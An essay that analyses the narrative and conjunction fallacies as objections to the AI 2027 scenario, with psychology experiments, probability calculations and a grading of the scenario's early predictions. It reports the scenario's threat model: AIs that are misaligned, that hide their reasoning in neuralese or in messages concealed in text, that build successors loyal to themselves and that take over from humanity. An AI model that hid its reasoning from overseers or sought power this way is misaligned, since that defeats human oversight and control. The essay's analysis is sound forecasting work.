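# The Narrative Fallacy as an Objection to Detailed AI Scenarios

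## What the narrative fallacy is and why added detail persuades

A common objection to detailed AI scenarios is that they convince people by being good stories, which does not make them likely. Each added event makes the scenario more vivid and easier to believe but lowers the chance that all of it will happen.

A scenario here is a concrete account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability attached. The narrative fallacy objection is usually aimed at AI 2027, a month-by-month path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. The objection's name comes from the sixth chapter of *The Black Swan* (2007) by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about chance. Many critics never use Taleb's term and instead talk about the "conjunction fallacy", which comes from psychology, or "burdensome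 details", a phrase of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The three ideas overlap less than this loose usage suggests.

### Taleb's argument

Taleb's starting point is that people find it very hard to "look at sequences of facts without weaving an explanation into them". He has no quarrel with explanation as such. Explanations tie facts together and make them easier to remember, and the trouble starts when they increase the feeling of understanding without increasing the understanding. That is the narrative fallacy. (LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, uses this passage of Taleb's as its wiki definition of the term.)

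The habit is mostly involuntary. In one experiment Taleb describes, psychologists asked women to pick their favourite from twelve identical pairs of nylon stockings and explain why they chose it. The women mentioned texture, feel and colour.

Taleb argues that people look for patterns because facts are hard to gather, store and retrieve, and a pattern takes up less memory than the facts it replaces. Suppose a 500-page book consists of words drawn at random from a dictionary. Nobody can shorten it without losing something, so a traveller who needs the message has to carry all 100,000 words. If the book instead repeats one sentence from cover to cover, the traveller can write down the sentence and leave the book at home. When people reduce events to a pattern, they leave out the random part, so the need to simplify also makes them think the world is less random than it is. The part they leave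 out includes what Taleb calls Black Swans, rare events with enormous consequences that nobody saw coming.

Taleb borrows an example from the novelist E. M. Forster, who contrasts "The king died and the queen died" with "The king died, and then the queen died of grief." The second version contains more information, yet it is easier to remember because grief connects the two deaths. Stories are dangerous for forecasting because adding a detail can make the whole story feel simpler.

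It is also very easy to come up with causes. On the day in December 2003 when US forces captured Saddam Hussein, Bloomberg News ran a headline at 13:01 that linked a rise in US Treasury bonds to the capture. Half an hour later the bonds had fallen, and Bloomberg linked the fall to the capture as well.

Taleb says that if you ask someone reading an Agatha Christie novel how likely each suspect is to be the murderer, the answers will add up to well over 100% unless the reader keeps a written tally, and to over 200% for a really good novel. If there is only one murderer, consistent probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Taleb offers no data for this, but it is easy to see how it would happen. The novelist gives every suspect a motive, and the reader judges each story by itself, without lowering the probabilities of the other suspects.

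His other example compares two versions of a story. "Joey seemed happily married. He killed his wife" sounds less likely to most people than "Joey seemed happily married. He killed his wife to get her inheritance." But the first version must be at least as likely, since it also covers the cases in which Joey killed her out of jealousy or in a fit of madness.

### The conjunction rule and the experiments behind it

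Joey's case is an instance of a theorem, the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Every possible future in which A and B both happen is a future in which A happens, so "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. This is true even if A and B are not independent, such as when B causes A. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone judges "A and B" to be more probable than A.

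The classic evidence is Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda: 31, single, outspoken, bright, a philosophy graduate who as a student cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice. Then they asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The feminist bank teller was the choice of 85%. They argue that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller, so the added detail improves the match.

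The same paper has experiments much closer to scenarios, which are chains of events rather than character sketches like Linda. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of various events in 1983, on a scale from under 0.01% to 50% or more. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which suits numbers spread over a wide range) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood.

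Taleb mistakenly describes the subjects of this experiment as forecasting professionals. They were students, and the professionals answered other questions. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were working analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

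Added detail seems to persuade through the causal link it suggests rather than through the extra words. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second option. When the researchers moved the age to an unrelated Mr. G., so that the details were the same but no longer connected, the figure dropped to 29%.

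They also ran an experiment very like Taleb's Joey example. Students ranked the likelihood of what the police might conclude about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under investigation. One group's options included that he had killed an employee, while the other group's version added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Only 23% of the first group ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the second group.

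### What the results do and don't establish

Researchers have argued about these findings for four decades, and some of the objections are good.

The obvious objection is that people who see both options read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist", in which case they broke no rule. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in several ways. They had 119 people rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read one as excluding the other, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When they changed the short option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still judged the feminist bank teller more likely. The objection doesn't apply to the forecasters because, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read the shorter one as "suspension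 but no invasion".

A more interesting objection concerns the word "probable". In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that people take it to mean something like "plausible" or "a credible story". They consider this a sensible guess, since there would be no reason to describe Linda if the experimenter wanted a mathematical probability. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule, and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary foreigner. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. The study is tiny, but its explanation of the Linda result is fairly convincing. It also applies to AI scenarios, since someone who calls AI 2027 plausible may only mean that the story is coherent, and that isn't an error.

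This explanation works less well for the forecasters, who were choosing percentages, and it doesn't explain why people make the same mistake with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of these students, 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses, but it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

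Wording and format clearly matter, however. In a question about heart attacks and age, Tversky and Kahneman themselves cut the error rate from 65% to 25% by asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage". Ralph Hertwig thought that counting people in this way, with an unambiguous phrase in place of "and", would make the effect vanish. Kahneman disagreed, and the two of them ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as referee. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report a result that neither side expected. These are the average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda, when different people judged each category and the longer one used Hertwig's clearer wording, "and are":

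| What else people judged | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|
| One other category | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| Nothing else | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Five other categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 22.8 |

So the effect disappeared when people considered one item by itself and came back when they had to compare it with others. The experiment with one other category produced no effect for a second character, James, a bohemian who might be a Republican.

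Yudkowsky takes a much firmer line in a passage quoted in Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. He says researchers have questioned this bias so often that it is now among the best replicated. That seems roughly right for Linda but too strong in general. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the joint experiments with a preregistered plan. They replicated the Linda effect and found no support for the ambiguity explanation, but again found no effect for James. FORRT, a group that tracks replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The argument about "and" is also unsettled. In a later version of it, Hertwig and two colleagues defended the supposed errors as reasonable readings of ordinary language, which Tentori and Crupi (2011) dispute.

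The objection that matters most for scenarios is that the extra detail may tell people something. An analyst asked only about a diplomatic break in 1983 might not think of Poland, while one who reads about an invasion of Poland has a real reason to consider a break more likely. Tversky and Kahneman partly concede this. They describe the California earthquake as a "reminder" that such a flood could happen, and they found that a suggested motive raises estimates when it is reasonable, fairly likely and doesn't come to mind unprompted. If that is what happened, the group given the detailed version may have been about right, and the group given only the outcome too low. We can't tell from the data which estimate was wrong, only that the two are inconsistent. There is a hint of the same effect in the table above, where the estimate for feminist bank tellers hardly changes between the last two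 rows while the estimate for plain bank tellers falls by a third.

Such a reminder is a reason to raise the probability of the *outcome*, by whatever route, but the outcome always stays at least as probable as the outcome plus one particular route to it. After reading a scenario, a reader can reasonably think its ending is likelier than they had supposed, but not that the whole story is likelier than its ending. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people make this mistake because "how likely is a break if Russia invades?" is an easier question than "how likely is an invasion and a break?", and their high answer to the first raises their answer to the second. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they think scenarios can be highly misleading as a main tool for judging probabilities.

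### Burdensome details

Knowing the conjunction rule wouldn't have helped the forecasters in Istanbul, because each of them saw only one statement and had nothing to compare it to. In *Burdensome Details* (September 2007), Yudkowsky says they should have noticed the word "and" and recoiled from it. He says they should also have asked how likely a suspension of relations was for *any* reason, which might have brought other causes to mind.

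He thinks they needed to cut their estimate by "a factor of four, at least". The published averages differ by a factor of about 3.4, so a cut of that size would only make the two groups' estimates equal. Since relations could also break down without an invasion of Poland, the cut should be larger, and four is a fair rounding if the lower group was right. If the lower group had forgotten about Poland, it should have raised its own estimate, and the other group needed a smaller cut.

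Yudkowsky then gives a way of doing the sum. In a 1981 experiment, 68% of subjects thought it more likely that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut federal support to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky measures how unlikely a claim is in bits, where each bit halves the probability. Cutting support to local governments might or might not happen: 1 bit, or 1 in 2. Support for unwed mothers looks very unlikely: 4 bits, or 1 in 16. Bits add where probabilities multiply, so the package costs

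1 + 4 = 5 bits, or 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32.

People seem to average the bits instead of adding them. The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5 bits, or about 1 in 6, which makes the package look much likelier than its less likely half. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because 48% of Tversky and Kahneman's subjects ranked a combination above *both* of its parts in a question about a student running a mile. Adding the bits is also correct only if the 4 bits measure how unlikely support for unwed mothers is *given* the cuts to local governments, a condition the essay leaves out. If Reagan would have agreed to one only in exchange for the other, the total would be less than 5 bits, though never less than the figure for the support alone.

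The second half of the advice is to consider each detail separately and ask, "How do we know this detail?" Yudkowsky's example is a futurist who describes a slide into nanotechnological war, in which China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement. How does the futurist know it will be China? Evidence that such a war could happen is not evidence about who starts it, but when one story includes both claims, support for the first seems to support the second.

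The rule applies to reassuring stories too. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, warns about arguments that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, where the failure of any one of them could be fatal. Each added condition makes such an argument less likely to hold, just as each added detail makes a disaster scenario less likely. Yudkowsky adds that people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen, which is about 48% if the events are independent.

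### Which charge is which

Taleb's narrative fallacy is mainly about explaining the past. Kahneman describes it that way in *The Illusion of Understanding*, a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), using Google as his example. Two students have a clever idea, nearly every decision they make turns out well, and their story seems to teach how to succeed. But no version of that story would have let anyone predict Google's success, because it leaves out everything that could have gone wrong and didn't. The fallacy harms forecasts indirectly, because people who believe they understand how the last decade happened expect to foresee the next one. The objection therefore applies mainly to an AI scenario's account of the recent progress it extends into the future, and to the reader's sense of now understanding how AI develops.

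The conjunction fallacy is much narrower than the narrative fallacy. It consists of judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone, so it requires two probabilities. Someone who writes a forty-step scenario and gives it one chance in a million has not thereby committed it. "Burdensome details" is a working habit for avoiding the mistake when considering only one of the two probabilities. A critic who invokes Taleb should be able to name something the scenario's writers wrongly think they understand, whereas a critic who invokes the conjunction rule needs to find a probability that is too high.

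To avoid the narrative fallacy, Taleb recommends making conjectures and running experiments, or making predictions that can fail, rather than giving up talk of causes. He favours experiments over storytelling and experience over history, and suggests that people keep a tally of how their predictions turn out. He also accepts stories if they are used to convey the right message. A scenario with dates meets these standards better than most narratives do, because anyone can check its predictions against what happens.

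## Working out what a scenario claims and how probable it is

Before readers can estimate how probable AI 2027 is, they need to decide what it claims, and its own defenders disagree about that.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style.

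OpenBrain calls its systems Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. By early 2026 Agent-1 makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. A month later Agent-3 can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developers didn't intend. In October someone leaks the safety team's warnings to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

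The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually replaces humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control.

The authors wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next", then scrapping the draft and starting again. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and published separate forecasts on subjects such as computing power, timelines and the goals AIs might develop. They consider the scenario much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards, because until then it mostly extends existing trends.

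### Four possible claims

Someone who calls AI 2027 likely or unlikely could be talking about any of these:

- the exact story, with every event in its month
- the most likely path, meaning that no other story told in as much detail is more probable
- one sample from a wide range of futures, written out to show what such a future could look like
- a type of outcome, such as people losing control of AI soon after it takes over AI research

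Nobody seems to claim that the AI 2027 scenario will happen exactly as written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the host suggested that many of the concrete details are unlikely, but that any real future will contain many unlikely details too. Lifland thought that was "pretty right" and said the team had tried to get the most important points right, or to write what they thought most likely.

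*AI 2027* comes closest to describing itself as a "most likely path". Its website gives the goal as "predictive accuracy". In a note from November 2025, its authors say that 2027 was their modal year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The modal year is the single most likely one, while the median has half the probability on each side. The median is later because AGI could not arrive much before 2027 but could easily arrive decades after it.

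Alexander says more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. He says the team kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "would be annoying to change". He suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least this fast, without accounting for the probability of the rest of the plot.

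A story made of the most likely steps can also be unusual as a whole. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agrees with much of the scenario but calls it "unrealistically smooth" in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. To see why, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it ten times. The most likely exact sequence is ten heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But that sequence has a probability of only 0.6%, and a typical run includes about four tails. Asking "what would happen next" at each step of a scenario tends to produce a story like the ten heads, without the less likely events that a typical course of events would include.

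Harms argues that tail events, such as a war, a terrorist attack or tariffs on AI chips, can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Overlooking such events is the planning fallacy, the habit of estimating how long a project will take by imagining that every stage goes to plan. Harms therefore puts the most likely story at the end of 2027 but the median around 2030 or 2031. Adding a couple of shocks would make AI 2027 look more like real history but even less likely to come true as written.

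Other defenders say the details are there to make the future concrete and don't need to be correct. On this view, the authors have a broad range of futures in mind, and the best way to explain it to outsiders is to draw one sample and write it up. That's a good reason to write a scenario, but it doesn't fit what the authors say they were doing. A random sample of ten tosses would usually include some tails. Another problem is that if the details are only illustrations, the scenario gets no credit for correct ones, just as it isn't faulted for wrong ones. Both count if the goal is predictive accuracy.

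Most readers probably care about the type of outcome, which can be fairly likely even when each story that leads to it is very unlikely.

### Essential steps and incidental details

To judge how probable a type of outcome is, a reader has to find the scenario's essential steps, the ones its main conclusion depends on. The reader can tell these from incidental details by changing a part of the scenario and checking whether the ending still makes sense.

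AI 2027 separates incidental details from essential ones in a few places. In March 2027 Agent-3 begins to reason in "neuralese", feeding long lists of numbers back into itself. Until then the models have had to write out their longer reasoning as text, which people can read. AI 2027 says that if neuralese doesn't arrive, something else could have the same effect. For example, AIs might think in an efficient artificial language, or companies might train the written reasoning to look nice, so that AIs learn to hide messages in it. But if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, AI 2027 says misalignment would probably be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". So it is close to essential to the scenario that people can't read the AI's reasoning, but neuralese is only one way that could happen.

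In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is far better at politics than the best human lobbyist, but the authors think the plot would still work if it were only as good as a typical lobbyist. Harms doubts that China would have stolen Agent-2 by February 2027, but thinks that China nationalising its AI companies could provoke much the same American reaction.

OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals also looks incidental. A member of the team, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, conceded that the race was closer than the scenario depicts, but said a lead of a couple of months still seemed a reasonable guess. The team's organisation, the AI Futures Project, later wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a version in which two rivals are only a month behind.

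| In the story | What the race ending depends on |
|---|---|
| Agent-3 reasons in neuralese | People can't follow the AI's reasoning |
| China steals Agent-2 | A rival is close enough to make a pause look costly |
| The committee votes 6–4 to continue | The people in charge carry on despite warning signs |
| Agent-5 is a superhuman lobbyist | Officials give AI more and more authority |

Which steps are essential depends on the conclusion. Someone asking only whether superintelligence could arrive by the end of 2027 can ignore the committee. If the concern is losing control of AI at any date, the year doesn't matter, and the race ending then seems to have about five essential steps: AI takes over most AI research; this speeds up progress a great deal despite limited computing power; training gives the most capable systems goals nobody intended; the people in charge don't notice, or notice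 and continue; and the AI gains so much power that nobody can stop it.

### How critics make the objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argues that narrative technique takes the place of forecasting. He brings up the Linda experiment and, with help from a novelist, points to particular techniques. He says the scenario switches to politics when it should explain how Agent-3 works, so the reader learns about Agent-3 through officials who have seen it in a briefing. In the scenario, Agent-2 gets smarter every day because datacentres produce synthetic training data for it. Marcus replies that this works for maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to do it for questions like what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

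These are good objections because each challenges the basis for a specific claim. Marcus goes too far when he says that AI 2027 offers no causal mechanism at all. AI 2027 explains neuralese and its main training method at some length, and he mostly dismisses both as science fiction jargon. He does credit the timelines appendix with a decent argument that superhuman coding *could* arrive by 2027, but notes that only one of its three forecasts gives this at least a 50% chance. That's a fair criticism of anyone who presents 2027 as the expected date, but such probabilities are roughly what you would expect from forecasters who call 2027 their mode and put their medians later.

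Marcus doesn't mention Taleb, and critics who use the term "narrative fallacy" against AI 2027 seem to be rare. Some do object that a coherent story isn't evidence, because someone can always write an equally coherent one with a different ending. AI 2027 itself presents two endings that start from roughly the same premises, a race ending in which AI replaces humanity and a slowdown ending in which people keep control. Both are easy to follow, so a reader needs some other reason to think one more likely. Harms thinks the race ending is the only realistic one and that the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles", but that judgment comes from beliefs about how hard AI is to control and has little to do with the quality of the story.

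### Multiplying the steps

Marcus also offers a calculation. Suppose the scenario needs eight things to happen, each has a 5% chance, and they are independent, so that one happening doesn't affect the chance of another. Then the probability of all eight is

0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 26 billion. Marcus says that 5% is generous.

Marcus multiplies correctly, but he is estimating the probability of a very narrow outcome, that within a decade AI will have replaced humanity with domesticated human-like creatures. That image comes from the last pages of the race ending. Few people worried about AI would be much less worried by an outcome in which it killed everyone without breeding the creatures. Marcus also doesn't list his eight steps, and he wants a probability for neuralese, which AI 2027 treats as replaceable.

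The assumption of independence matters even more. The general rule for a chain of events is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and so on for longer chains. Each probability after the first is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened. If the early steps make the later ones more likely, the conditional probabilities can be much higher than the ones a reader would give to each step by itself. With eight steps the result is extremely sensitive to them:

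| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000000004% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Two people who disagree only about whether a typical step deserves 60% or 80% will end up a factor of ten apart.

There may also be several ways to reach the same type of outcome. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to people losing control of AI, each with a 1.7% chance. Then the chance of the outcome is 17%, even though a scenario describing any one route is very probably wrong. So a critic can be right that AI 2027 is improbable even if AI 2027 is right to warn about the outcome it describes.

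This argument is easy to abuse too. TFD warns in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. If each of the ten routes has a 0.3% chance, the total is 3%. The routes may also share a weak step. If all ten require AI to take over AI research, being too confident about that step inflates the estimate for every route. Anyone who argues that something could go wrong in many ways therefore needs to name those ways and estimate the probability of each.

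### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to splitting an outcome into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities to get a tiny number. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time of Yudkowsky's post, Trump had passed four of them. The two remaining stages at 50% each would leave him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets had him at 74%.

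Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes. They don't use conditional probabilities, or don't adjust the later probabilities enough when they imagine the early steps succeeding. (Once Trump had won most of the primaries, he was a much stronger candidate than in August 2015.) They also forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. And they avoid probabilities like 95% because these sound overconfident, so anyone can get a low total by adding more steps.

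This describes a real problem, but the evidence in the post is thin. A forecaster who gives fifty events a 2% chance each should expect one of them to happen, and Yudkowsky picked Silver's forecast after it had started to look bad. Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he defends estimating in stages as a way to make yourself think through the steps and avoid the planning fallacy. He also points out that it would take many more than two examples to find out whether the method helps or hurts.

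The best-known case in AI is a 2023 estimate that gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. The forecasters multiplied conditional probabilities of between 16% and 95% for a series of steps in software, hardware and politics. Critics accused them of the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that some of the figures were far too low for conditional probabilities. If someone had already found the algorithms for AGI, for instance, the AGI could help make the hardware cheaper. The forecasters had explicitly conditioned each step on the earlier ones, however. The critics may well have been right about the numbers, but they were disagreeing with the forecasters about AI, and calling the estimate a fallacy wrongly suggested a mistake in logic.

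Harms has a more recent example with figures that are easy to follow. A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone by giving humanity five ways to escape. We might never build superintelligence (10%), ordinary training might make it safe (70%), better methods might make it safe (70%), we might see the danger and shut it down (60%), or it might be unable to defeat us (20%). A catastrophe requires all five to fail:

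0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he was assuming at each stage that the earlier escapes had failed. Harms isn't convinced he did this thoroughly enough and lists routes the stages leave out, such as someone deliberately using a superintelligence to kill people.

It is worth seeing how much the conditioning matters. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, that suggests the problem is hard, so the chance that better methods succeed should fall, perhaps from 70% to 40%. If companies have then gone ahead anyway, they may also be the kind of companies that ignore warning signs, so suppose the chance of a shutdown falls from 60% to 40%. Now the total is

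0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 7.8%,

three times as high. But it is also possible that the early failures would frighten governments into acting. Then the chance of a shutdown should go up and the total should come down. Noticing that the steps are correlated doesn't tell you which way to move the answer. Someone has to argue for the correlation.

AI 2027 offers a reasonable argument of this kind for its technical steps. Each agent helps to build the next, so if AI can do all of a company's coding, it is more likely to take over the rest of the research soon. Competition with China connects many of the political steps in the same way, because the fear of losing explains both the rushed safety work and the vote to continue. It is much less clear that the technical steps make the political ones more likely. Very capable AI makes the race seem more important, but it could also make officials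 more willing to stop the race.

### Late steps and failed steps

Marcus says that if AI agents that are great at AI research don't arrive by the end of 2025, everything after that point "gets moved back". He also writes that "If any single step doesn't transpire, the entire scenario falls apart." These are very different consequences. If Agent-3 arrives in 2029, the rest of the story could still happen two years late. But if AIs keep reasoning in honest English and their developers spot the misalignment in time, the race ending never happens.

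A step that happens late counts as a failure only if the claim includes a deadline. A reader might give AI a 20% chance of automating coding by March 2027 and a 90% chance of doing it by 2040. When calculating the scenario's probability, the reader would then use 0.2 or 0.9 for that step, depending on which claim they are judging.

A long delay can still change how a scenario ends. Harms recalls Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that he is much less worried about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030, and Harms agrees. Extra years give researchers more time to learn how to control AI and governments more time to pass laws, so the later dangerous steps become less likely. A reader who moves the events of AI 2027 to 2035 has to estimate the probability of those steps again.

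## Checking a scenario against what happened

AI 2027 gives months and numbers, so readers can check its early claims. Taleb accepts this kind of test, but it is easy to do badly.

A fair check starts with a list of dated claims, but even the list can be disputed. In a comment thread on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader asks when Agent-0 and Agent-1 are supposed to come out, because the website and a widely shared graph seem to give different dates. The grader should then score measured quantities, such as revenue, separately from plot events, which are much easier to grade generously. The last step is to compare the results with forecasts by people who wrote no story, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether the scenario did well or the questions were easy.

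It also helps to write down in advance what would change the verdict. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) does this for each of the eight predictions it grades from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on AGI by 2027.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a predecessor to AI 2027, is an imagined history of each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote 2022 first, then assumed it had happened and wrote 2023, and so on. He complained that "Most stories are written backwards", from an ending the author already has in mind. He also expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his account.

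It diverged less than he expected. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's claims:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 claims, 19 were right, but the share falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Kokotajlo foresaw the path from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to agents. He wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that AI propaganda would help split the internet into separate ideological camps. To the grader, the technical claims seemed more accurate than the social ones. That matters for AI 2027 because its race ending depends on what officials and company leaders decide.

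The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relying mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027.

Selection is a bigger problem. People still discuss the 2021 essay because it turned out well, and hardly anyone goes back to grade the scenarios that didn't. If enough people write scenarios, one will look prophetic by luck. Kokotajlo said he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years" in an interview with Clara Collier, reported in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026). In *What 2026 looks like*, he had challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed but more accurate story of their own from 2021. That is a fair reply to critics who have the benefit of hindsight, but it can't show that writing stories year by year is a good way to forecast. To show that, someone would have to grade all the scenarios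 people wrote in 2021, including the forgotten ones.

AI 2027 is a cleaner test, because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

### AI 2027's first year

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario. They estimated a pace for each measured quantity, where 1 means reality is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as the scenario. For example, AI 2027 predicted valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

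| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario predicted revenue accurately but clearly missed on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% at the time of the prediction, and it rose 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13.

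Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on how they average. Seven of the fifteen predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category instead because they think computing power is less central to tracking AI progress. To their credit, they chose the method that gave the less flattering number. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

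### Forecasts made without a story

A scenario that runs too fast by a quarter or so is still more accurate than most other forecasts, which were too slow by a larger margin.

The 2025 grading already includes a small comparison. Respondents to a forecasting survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, so they overestimated progress on the benchmark, much as AI 2027 did. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

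Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with outcomes more broadly, over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI researchers also underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

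Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, based partly on a figure of 70–90% that comes from the scenario's own authors. Todd also checks its revenue forecast for September 2026 and finds that revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. AI 2027 has the largest company earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The comparison is weighted towards benchmarks and revenue, which have grown very quickly. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

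### The November 2026 update

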